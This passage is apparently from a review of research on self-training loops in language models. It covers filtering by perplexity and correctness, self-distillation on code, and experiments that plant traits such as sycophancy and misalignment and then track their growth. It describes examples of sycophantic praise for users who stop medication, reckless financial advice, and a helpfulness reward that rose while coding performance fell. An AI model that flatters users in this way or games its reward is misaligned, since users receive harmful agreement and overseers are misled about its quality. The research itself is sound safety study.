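In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) report much better results with a score based on the model's own probabilities. They ran ten rounds with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, starting each round from the previous round's weights. In each round, they kept the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity under the current model, which Mitchell calls surplexity filtering.

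Without the filter, training only on the newest model-written text caused token loops. LLaMA-2-7B received the first 64 tokens of a human text and added up to 64 of its own, at a temperature of 0.6. By round 5, one continuation consisted of "The church is a" repeated, and in round 10 another repeated the sentence "The place was like a war zone." These are individual examples, and the study gives no count of loops. It does show that the model's next-token predictions became more confident. When the prompts came from a mixture of encyclopaedia articles, news and scientific abstracts, HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 23% of its original value.

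With the filter, the model's predictions stayed less concentrated than under any other selection rule in the study. HellaSwag accuracy was slightly higher than in a loop that trained on randomly chosen human documents.

However, the filter could select from 15,000 human documents as well as all the model-written text from earlier rounds, and nearly all the documents it selected were human. Human text surprises a model more than its own writing does, so the filter largely replaced the synthetic data with human data. This would be useful to a developer with an unlabeled mix of human and synthetic text, but it is little evidence about loops without human text. Mitchell's loops had no human text, and a similar score had no significant effect on variety in them.

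The few model-written documents that passed the filter mostly came from early rounds. Gambetta and colleagues recalculated perplexity with the latest model every time, so once a model had trained on news articles, other news articles had lower perplexity and the filter switched to scientific abstracts. This constant switching may have kept the model from converging on one style.

To test the effect of surprising text separately from that of human authorship, researchers had the original LLaMA-2-7B write 10,000 documents. They sorted these into ten groups by perplexity and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. Training on the least surprising groups made the copies' predictions most concentrated. This is close to what one would expect, because low-perplexity text consists largely of tokens the model already favours. The test covered only one round, so it doesn't show that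 selecting surprising text would work over many rounds.

Selecting for surprise also risks keeping random words, since they would score highest. Gambetta and colleagues found well-formed text among the model-written documents with the highest perplexity, but they suggest an upper limit on perplexity for less controlled data. Such a limit would matter more in those of Liu and Han's loops whose output turned into lists of unrelated words.

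### When predictable text is the better choice

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that keeping the output with the lowest perplexity can help. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise every article in the dataset. A model trained on the summaries with the lowest perplexity wrote better summaries than the model that had produced them. A model trained on randomly selected summaries at best nearly matched the original.

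Feng and colleagues needed summaries that matched their articles, while Gambetta and colleagues wanted the model's predictions to stay varied. A model may be more certain of a summary when it has understood the article well. Feng and colleagues also used many articles that the first model had never trained on, so the new model could learn from the articles even though its predecessor had written the summaries.

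This experiment also ran for a single round. Over many rounds, filtering for low perplexity would consistently favour predictable text, much as a low sampling temperature does.

### Filters that judge quality

Guo, Shang and colleagues scored the stories in each round with a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English sentences, and left the lowest-scoring 20% out of the next training set. Variety in wording and sentence structure fell much faster than without the filter. They suggest that such filters favour common, less inventive text.

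Removing a fifth of the stories can raise the share of a favoured kind of text by up to 25% in one round, and by up to about threefold over the five rounds of synthetic training in this experiment. A weakness of the comparison is that the filtered training sets were also smaller, and there was no control that removed a random fifth.

Guo, Wu and Yiu included a random-selection control in their ten-round loops. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. One loop kept the best 70% of passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept everything.

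Without a filter, compositionality in LLaMA-2-7B fell from 0.41 to 0.31 over ten rounds. It ended at 0.33 with random selection and 0.48 with task-based selection. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar words was 21% without a filter and 41% with task-based selection. Task-based selection also reduced the decline in irregular verb forms from 43% to 15%.

The random control shows that the benefit came from which passages the filter kept. But the benefit may not last, because compositionality peaked at 0.51 in round 5 and had fallen to 0.48 by round 10. The effect remained when Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, did the scoring. This matters because the original scoring model came from the same family as the models in the loop and could have favoured text that resembled its own.

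The studies used different models, kinds of text and measures, so they can't show whether filters should judge content and ignore style. If the studies had swapped filters, the acceptability filter might have preserved compositionality, and the task-based filter might have reduced the variety of stories.

### How good an outside judge has to be

The scoring model in the task-based filter added information from outside the loop. Feng and colleagues examined how useful such outside checks are. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a computer can check every answer. With greedy decoding, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the true values. When beam search produced 50 candidates for each matrix, 60.4% of the matrices had at least one candidate within 1%. But the model's own perplexity was a poor way to find those candidates,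 and choosing the one with the lowest perplexity gave an accuracy of only 19.2%.

A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers performed worse than the model that generated them, even though this dataset was 50 times the size of the original training set. Training on only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

A check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, and the check keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Feng and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited data, that the next model learns the right rule if

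$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

This condition is met when correct answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If 60% of the answers are wrong, training on all of them fails, but a check that keeps every correct answer and half of the wrong ones leaves 40 correct answers for every 30 wrong ones, which is enough.

A model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at selecting them. In the news experiment, Feng and colleagues also selected LLaMA-2's summaries by their perplexity under a fine-tuned LLaMA-3, which wrote better summaries than LLaMA-2. This worked about as well as random selection and worse than selection by LLaMA-2. Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked best, and training on only the top eighth even beat training on all the human summaries. But that filter requires a human summary of every article, so a developer who could use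 it would have little need for synthetic summaries.

### Keeping only correct answers

Mathematics and programming problems often come with an answer or a test, which makes an outside check easy. STaR, an early method that uses such a check, samples solutions with their reasoning, keeps those that reach the correct answer, trains on them and repeats the process. ReST-EM later followed the same basic pattern. The model can improve in such loops because its correct attempts are identified with an answer key.

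In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) studied how long the improvement lasts. They tested LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on common sense, mathematics and programming. They first trained each model on the solutions in the datasets. The model then wrote 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75, and the next round trained it further on the correct ones. Other versions used DPO with pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or alternated between DPO and training on correct answers.

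Training on correct answers alone raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.6% after the first round to 53.9%. On MATH, a much harder set of problems, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 8.1%. LLaMA-3-8B barely improved at programming, from 44.2% to 44.8%. The second figure in each pair comes from the best round, chosen by test score, so it somewhat overstates the improvement. Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

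The best training method depended on how often the model was already right. On GSM8K, about 40% of LLaMA-2-7B's sampled answers were correct at first, and training on correct answers worked better than DPO. DPO worked better for Mistral-7B, which started at 63%.

While accuracy rose, the variety of solutions fell, and the models got worse at problems unlike those they had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this self-improvement reversal. A developer who tracks only accuracy on the original benchmark would miss both declines.

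A correctness filter can reduce variety even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose a model uses method A for 60% of its answers and method B for the rest, and A is right 90% of the time while B is right 60%. Of every 100 answers, the filter keeps 54 that use A and 24 that use B, so A's share rises to 69%. If training copies these shares and the success rates stay the same, A's share reaches 92% after five rounds. Accuracy rises from 78% to 88%, but the model becomes much less likely to solve problems that require method B.

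Filters that check the final answer probably remove most token loops, because a solution that repeats itself until the length limit never reaches an answer. But a solution that repeats a few steps and then gives the right answer still passes. The filter also keeps correct solutions that all look alike, even when there are thousands of them.

### Training on unchecked code

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved models without checking whether any answers were correct. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They call this simple self-distillation.

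All six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, going from 42.4% of problems solved on the first attempt to 55.3%, and the smallest gain was 2.1 percentage points. For the Qwen models, the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts rose more than first-attempt accuracy, which suggests that their solutions had not become more alike. But Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.5 points on the first attempt and only 1 point with five attempts, and GPT-OSS-20B lost 1.3 points with five attempts on an older set of problems.

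Changing the temperature without training did not produce the same gains. Across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved between 41.3% and 43.5% of the problems. To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the closing bracket of an expression. At a "fork", several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. Locks need a low temperature and forks a higher one, but a model normally generates the whole program at one temperature.

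Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 96%, and 100 wrong tokens share the remaining 4% equally. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the chance of a wrong token to about 36%. Top-p sampling with $p=0.95$ removes all the wrong tokens at this position from the training text. A model that learns the resulting distribution perfectly can then write at the higher temperature without making an error there. At a fork where two approaches have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the same sampling keeps both, and a temperature of 1.5 changes their probabilities to about 72% and 28%. Top-p sampling therefore filters individual tokens, and it removes more errors than useful alternatives.

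The result from simple self-distillation doesn't contradict the experiments in which self-training made models worse. Simple self-distillation is a single round that starts from a strong original model and uses problems the model didn't generate. Code also has many positions where one token is clearly right, so removing unlikely tokens usually removes mistakes, whereas in a story it may remove the most interesting word.

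Settings that help in one round could also do damage if repeated. In one series of tests, the best result came from training text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 from the ten most probable tokens. If training copied these probabilities perfectly, odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the right token would fall to 100 to 1 after one round and 1.3 to 1 after five. The model would still be limited to ten tokens, but it would choose among them almost at random. Real training copies less exactly, so the damage could take longer to appear.

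## Experiments that plant a behaviour and retrain for many rounds

Most of the experiments described so far measured general properties of the text, such as its variety or accuracy. A loop might also strengthen one particular tendency. In a research agenda on AI systems that help to train their successors, Quintin Pope imagines a model that is slightly biased against some group of people and cleans its own training data by deleting implausible texts. If it deletes favourable texts about the group more often than hostile ones, the next model learns from a more hostile collection and may delete even more of the favourable texts. Pope suggests that political attitudes and writing styles could reinforce themselves in the same way.

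Roe and colleagues tested this idea by planting a trait in a model, training a series of models on each other's output, and measuring whether the trait grew. They evaluated more than 1,000 models.

### Seven traits and a threshold for growth

Two of the seven traits are cheerful. "Lucky" is a superstitious optimism, and "bliss" is a mystical, effusive tone. The other five are hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and misalignment. The misalignment examples give reckless financial advice. In one sycophancy example, a user plans to replace all their books with rocks, and the model calls this a genius move.

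A small seed dataset of model-written examples, $D_{\text{seed}}$, plants the trait. The supervised loop then works as follows, where $\mathrm{FT}$ stands for fine-tuning and $P$ for a set of ordinary prompts:

$$M_{\text{seed}}=\mathrm{FT}(M_0,D_{\text{seed}}),\qquad D_1\sim M_{\text{seed}}(P),$$

$$M_j=\mathrm{FT}(M_0,D_j),\qquad D_{j+1}\sim M_j(P).$$

In a second version, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate model-written web pages. Each document began with a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager who wins a science competition.

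For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues call a run amplified if the average score $s$ satisfies

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ge 15.$$

If the seed model scores 40, for example, a model from the fourth round or later has to score at least 55. A single high round is enough, even if the score falls later. A run whose seed model scores above 85 can never count as amplified.

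### Supervised training mostly kept the trait or lost it

The traits were stable when there was plenty of data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs the trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

Traits grew mainly when there was very little data. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the lucky trait grew when the seed dataset had 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell to almost zero by round 6. Of the 270 document runs, 12 met the criterion: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, from Qwen3-32B, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but persisted or faded with 50.

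Random drift may explain part of this pattern. If half of a model's answers show the trait and each new model exactly reproduces the share in its training texts, chance alone typically moves that share by about 18 percentage points over four rounds with 30 texts per round. The change is about 6 points with 250 texts and 3 with 1,000. Random changes could therefore easily exceed a 15-point threshold at the sizes where Roe and colleagues saw growth. But drift would raise the trait as often as it lowers it, and they saw far more decay than growth. A fresh model trained on so few texts probably also learns the trait incompletely.

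### Repeating the runs that had shown growth

Roe and colleagues repeated amplified answer-based runs with new random seeds to test whether the growth was reproducible. They reused the original seed model in half of the repetitions and trained the seed model again in the other half. The table shows how many runs met the criterion.

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
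| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

One case that the paper features did not grow again in any of 10 repetitions, while a sycophancy case grew again in 5 of 10. Excluding hopelessness, only 7 of 110 runs with the original seed model grew again, about what one would expect if the original growth had mostly been luck. Hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs, which is too often to be an accident, so those seed models must have had some property that consistently pushed later rounds in the same direction.

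Only one of the 170 runs with a retrained seed model succeeded, but this is weak evidence that growth is rare, because the retrained model often had no trait to amplify. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples raised the score to just above 5, 16 raised it past 40, and 18 raised it past 80. With such a steep curve, changing the random seed was often enough to keep the model from acquiring the trait. These runs therefore mainly show how hard it is to plant a trait with so few examples.

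Document runs were somewhat more robust to changes in training settings. When Roe and colleagues changed the batch size and learning rate of amplified runs, most decayed but several still grew.

### When the trait grew, the text often broke down

By the time the amplified lucky model scored almost the maximum for luckiness, its answers were mostly repeated emojis associated with luck. Amplifying hopelessness also ended in loops, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct apologising over and over and Qwen3-4B-Instruct repeating single tokens or echoing the prompt. The amplified misalignment model stayed roughly grammatical but wrote short, repetitive insults. The retraining involved no steering vector or special prompt, so token loops can arise from a planted trait and ordinary prompts alone.

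The emoji case also raises doubts about the trait score. A judge model may well rate a long string of good-luck symbols as extremely lucky, although the text no longer expresses any belief about luck. A rising score can therefore mean either that the planted personality became stronger or that the model fell into a loop whose repeated token happens to fit the trait. Distinguishing the two requires checking the coherence score, the share of emojis or the answers themselves.

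Roe and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a partial safeguard, since a model that answers in emojis is useless and easy to notice. This argument applies less well to sycophancy, because the amplified models remained fluent as they praised users who had stopped taking their medication or who wanted to replace surgery with essential oils. Their answers relied heavily on one template of praise, but a quick check for broken text could still miss the problem.

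### Continued preference training amplified traits reliably

DPO, the preference method introduced in the first section, gave a very different result. The loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right],\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy, and a smaller value permits larger changes.

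Roe and colleagues planted each trait in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 pairs. In each later round, they used between 40 and 160 pairs, choosing the latest model's answers over the original model's. This imitates a company that keeps updating the same weights while its users keep preferring the newest model's style.

The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The first models in each series scored about the same as the original, so the loop amplified traits that the judge could barely detect at the start. Someone who tested only the seed model would probably have concluded that the planting had failed.

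When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The lucky and misanthropy traits stayed near their original scores under the standard settings. Holding the learning rate constant within each round raised the lucky score slightly. Adding 600 pairs per round produced some growth, but it stopped after the second round. Very high learning rates made most models incoherent without raising the trait much.

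### Why the starting point matters so much

Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to what each loop rewards. Supervised training imitates the previous model, and each imitation loses something. Continued DPO trains the model to resemble the previous model more and the original less, so every round pushes the model in the same direction.

The gradient shows this more precisely. One training step moves the weights in the direction

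$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-)\big].$$

As the section on unfiltered output explained, such gradients average to zero over texts that the model itself samples. A continued round starts from the model that wrote the chosen answers, so the first term is initially zero on average, and the second pushes the model away from the original model's answers. A restarted round starts from the model that wrote the rejected answers, so the second term is initially zero on average, and the first pulls the model towards the one that wrote the chosen answers, which is imitation again. These averages hold only approximately, since Roe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and used few pairs.

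The frozen copy doesn't prevent the drift, because the penalty limits how far the model moves in one round, not in total. Within a round, $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows, and the push weakens. But a continued loop makes a new frozen copy every round, which resets $m$ to zero and restores the push to full strength. For example, if each round doubles the odds of a lucky answer, an initial share of 5% reaches 63% after five continued rounds. If each round instead starts again from the original model and can only double the original odds, the share stays just below 10%.

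The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model. In that version, each model only has to show slightly more of the trait than the one two rounds before it, even if the difference is too small for the judge to measure.

Continued training alone is not enough to make a planted behaviour grow. Roe and colleagues found no clear growth in continued supervised training on documents. Hopelessness grew about as often under continued supervised training as under restarted training. The combination of continuing from the previous round's weights and comparing with an older model seems to matter most.

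Real preference data may add another feedback loop. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that if a model serves one group of users badly, developers will collect fewer queries from that group, so the next model will have less data to learn from. Restarting from the original model would limit this build-up but would also discard the useful changes from earlier rounds.

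### Shorter sentences and more branching

In most runs where DPO amplified the lucky trait, GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as coherent. Other measures changed more. In the DPO example that Roe and colleagues examined for side effects, the average number of characters per sentence had fallen sharply by round 4. A bliss model asked for advice wrote lines such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Each sentence makes sense, but the answer contains many more like it.

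They also calculated the branching factor, which is essentially the model's perplexity on its own answers, averaged over five answers to each question.

The branching factor rose as the lucky trait grew, which is evidence against a collapse into one stock answer. But in three runs with many pairs and a small $\beta$, it rose at first and then dropped sharply after round 2 or 3, and coherence also fell steeply. A developer who tracks the branching factor could therefore mistake the early rise for a good sign. Short sentences might cause part of the rise, because many different words can begin a new sentence. The measure also can't detect a sentence pattern that repeats with different words.

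### Studies in which a bias grew

Other studies report that biases do grow in self-training loops, although the original model usually had them already. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of every article, which became the next training set. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds and used a separate classifier to label each article's political leaning.

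Before fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share then climbed to 67.6% by round 6 and levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared.

The decoding method probably contributed. Wang and colleagues used deterministic decoding in every round to make the experiment reproducible. If a right-leaning continuation has a probability of 55% and a left-leaning one 45%, greedy decoding picks the right-leaning one every time. This can turn a slight preference into a large majority in the training data.

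The classifier is another source of uncertainty. It performed well on human articles (an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1), but the later models wrote repetitive text, and nobody knows how reliably it judges such text. Wang and colleagues checked whether the bias was only a side effect of poor quality. They rated each sentence with a gibberish detector and tested three countermeasures. One, called Preservation, controlled both the bias and the poor quality in the balanced experiment, but it didn't prevent the bias from growing in a second experiment that began with only centrist articles.

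They also looked for neurons whose changes tracked the bias or the text quality across 66 versions of GPT-2, and found two largely separate groups. They conclude that the two problems have different causes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they tested 9,216 neurons at a 5% significance threshold. About 460 neurons would pass each test by chance, and two groups selected by chance would also overlap very little.

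In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models predict people's occupations from short biographies. One measure is the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between genders in how often the model recognises the correct occupation. In the control, which repeated the training on human text, the gap stayed between roughly 11 and 13 points. In the loops with model-written text, it reached values between 14 and 20. The gap generally began to grow before performance on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell significantly, so someone who monitors only general ability would notice the change late.

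In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) predict this kind of growth from the theory of iterated learning, in which a chain of learners drifts towards what they already favour. They warn that repeated DPO may be especially risky because a single round already strengthens preferences from pretraining. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren and colleagues confirmed their prediction in an experiment where DPO on a model's own answers amplified a bias about answer length. That result agrees with those for continued DPO.

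Ren and colleagues also ran experiments without changing any weights. In one, a model sees which objects turn on a light, guesses the rule and writes new examples, which the next model reads in its prompt. If a bias grows along such a chain, this shows that examples can carry it from one model to the next, but not how much of it training would preserve.

Roe and colleagues also cite *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which they summarise as showing that training models on their own output can make the text more fluent while strengthening the models' preference for their own writing. If a self-training loop uses the model as its own judge, the filter could increasingly favour whatever the model already writes. However, the paper's title refers to self-refinement, which usually means that a model revises its answers after its own feedback. Ren and colleagues class that process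 as learning from context, so the result may not carry over directly to repeated fine-tuning.

Where the tendency came from may explain why these studies' results differ from the mostly stable traits. GPT-2 already favoured right-leaning and centrist articles, while the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored only about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness. If a restarted loop tends to return to the original model's habits, it should strengthen a tendency that model already had and lose a planted one. But hopelessness was the trait whose growth recurred most often, which this explanation doesn't predict. The studies also differ in their models, decoding and measures, so a convincing test would put a planted trait and an existing bias through the same loop.

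### An attempt to remove a planted behaviour

If planted traits tend to fade, self-training might be a way to remove harmful ones. A student course project from 2026 tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. The students applied ten rounds of simple self-distillation, the method that had improved code generation. In each round, the model answered 1,024 medical questions at a temperature of 1.6 and trained on its own answers.

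The share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, while the average coherence score rose from 68.5 to 79.3. The students suggest that top-k and top-p sampling removed harmful tokens when they were improbable. When they started from a more strongly misaligned model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 15.2% to 19.0%. They argue that harmful tokens were probable enough in this model to remain after this filtering, so training reinforced them.

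This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The students ran each condition once, and each percentage comes from 400 answers to just eight questions. Even if all the answers were independent, a difference between 17.5% and 13.5% would arise by chance about one time in eight. The strongly misaligned starting model should also behave exactly like the starting model of the first experiment, because the students had measured that one with the harmful change multiplied by five, but one measurement gave 15.2% and the other 17.5%. That gap is more than half the size of the reported improvement. A separate run on a mildly misaligned version, in which the rate fell from 10.2% to 5.8%, gives somewhat better support.

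### One planting and no repeated intervention

Roe and colleagues planted each trait only once, so their supervised results show whether a tendency can sustain itself. This is a harder condition than most deliberate self-training loops would involve. Under the toy rule from the theory section, the same model can lose a trait planted once and still end up far from its starting point if the intervention is repeated.

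Continued DPO comes closest to a repeated intervention, since every round compares the newest model with an older one. Traits also grew most reliably in this setting. But DPO acts through the choice of preferred answers, while a steering vector changes how the model writes its answers. An experiment that applies the same vector before every round of supervised training would have to compare restarting from the original weights each round with continuing from the previous round's weights. It would also have to include a loop that uses the vector only in the first round.

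## What reports on large training runs show

Companies that build language models already train them on their own selected output, using far more text and computing power than the experiments above. Their technical reports sometimes mention repetition, usually in a sentence or two about how the developers dealt with it. If a report mentions too many emojis, the model almost certainly produced them. But a report that doesn't mention repetition is only weak evidence that there was none, because developers write these reports to present a finished model and rarely publish failed runs. They also seldom train a second copy of the model without its own output, so readers can't tell how much self-training contributed to the repetition.

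### Six rounds of selected answers in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained models with up to 405 billion parameters. After pretraining, Meta ran six rounds of further training. In each round, a chat model from an earlier round typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, filtered them strongly by keeping only the best. Meta then restarted from the pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on the selected answers and other data, and finished the round with direct preference optimization (DPO). In later rounds, Meta also used system prompts to give the sampled answers a particular tone, style or format.

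Such a filter can spread a habit quickly. If 5% of the answers contain emojis and the reward model always prefers those, 40% of the selected answers will contain emojis with 10 candidates per prompt, and 79% with 30. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its data. It deleted or edited such examples by rule and limited the share of apologetic ones. The report gives no counts for each round, so these habits may have grown in the loop or been there from the start.

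Meta also removed conversations that closely resembled others in the dataset. This keeps the samples varied, but comparing whole conversations could still miss a short phrase that many of them share.

Meta's report mentions actual loops only in connection with DPO. When the tokens that mark the start and end of a message counted towards the DPO loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspects that the loss was pushing the probability of these tokens both up and down, because they occur in chosen and rejected answers alike. If the token that ends an answer becomes too improbable, the model keeps writing after the answer is complete, which could explain the repetition. Meta excluded these tokens from the loss and added a term that keeps the chosen answers probable. This kind of loop can develop without many rounds of training, so finding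 one in a later round doesn't prove that it built up gradually.

The clearest evidence in Meta's report on self-training without an outside check comes from code. Training on data from a larger model improved the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only the conversations that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The harm from unchecked training may not occur generally, because the report doesn't quantify it and the simple self-distillation experiments described above improved smaller models by training them on unchecked code.

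Meta also tried a stricter filter, using earlier versions of Llama 3 to score code for correctness and style and keeping only answers with a perfect score. Benchmark results fell because the filter removed too many of the hard problems. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed the filter.

### Reinforcement learning as a self-training loop

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely, and the updated model writes the next answers.

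*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one large run in detail. Its training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the answers to the same question. If answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

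DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 answers, which DeepSeek used for 16 updates. Training ran for 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds of a continued loop, far more than in any of the supervised experiments. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so hundreds of rounds of self-training don't necessarily ruin a model, at least when a reliable check scores every answer.

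Reinforcement learning provides some protection that supervised rounds lack. A supervised filter can only discard a bad answer, while reinforcement learning directly lowers its probability. This discourages most token loops, because they leave the answer unfinished and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The model also generates new answers after every few updates, so a harmful pattern can start to reduce the reward soon after it appears.

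Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. DeepSeek used a small $\beta$ of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates. As in continued preference training, the penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved overall.

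Other developers omit the penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out because it often has little effect on reasoning or even does harm. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against an answer key.) *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an open mathematics model, warns that a model trained without the penalty can drift far from where it started.

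### Endless repetition in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's model card, *DeepSeek R1*, lists "endless repetition" among R1-Zero's problems, along with poor readability and language mixing. The introduction to the technical report mentions only the last two. It's unclear from these passages how often R1-Zero looped or whether loops became more common during training.

According to the model card, DeepSeek addressed these problems by training on selected examples before reinforcement learning. To create them, DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve problems at a temperature of 1.0 and kept solutions that were correct and readable and that passed a check for repetition. Human annotators and another model then rewrote the reasoning in a more natural style, and people checked the results.

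DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of such examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model, used them to train the original base model afresh, and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. The released model, R1, therefore went through filtering, rewriting and a restart, rather than just more rounds of training on R1-Zero. The report does not show which of these steps reduced the repetition.

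Decoding may also have caused some of the repetition. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that greedy decoding led to more repetition in long reasoning answers, so DeepSeek tested its models at a temperature of 0.6. But high temperatures made the text incoherent in the final training stage, so DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for that stage.

The evidence on language mixing is better because DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model both with and without a reward for staying in one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training. Adding it kept language use stable but slightly lowered coding performance. So reinforcement learning can gradually change a feature of the text that the reward doesn't measure. Repetition inside otherwise correct answers could build up in the same way, but DeepSeek doesn't report a similar test for repetition.

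A flawed reward can also make the model worse. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates.

Some repeated words seem harmless or even useful. R1-Zero rarely wrote "wait" early in training, wrote it occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after update 8,000. Ten words associated with checking one's work, including "wait", became five to seven times as common overall. DeepSeek sees this as a sign that the model learned to reconsider its steps. But Pipis and colleagues suggest that backtracking and reflection also make loops easier to enter, because they return the model to earlier steps.

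### Penalising loops or discarding them

The report on *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that can use tools, is rare in describing failed attempts. Its developers first removed answers from the training data if they reached the length limit, but then even more answers reached it. They think this happened because many of the removed answers were repetitive, so the model never received a signal to avoid repetition. When they kept these answers and gave them a negative reward, repetition decreased. Supervised loops train only on the answers they keep, so they may have more trouble getting rid of repetitive ones.

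They also tried to detect repetition by counting repeated n-grams, but this lowered the model's reasoning scores. The detector couldn't reliably distinguish a loop from useful work, such as checking a result with two similar tool calls that have different inputs.

*MiroMind-M1* reports better results with a repetition penalty that is larger the earlier the repetition begins. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with and without the penalty, its test scores were more stable during training with it. Penalizing early repetition more heavily may have helped, but the two projects also differ in their models and tasks.

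### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

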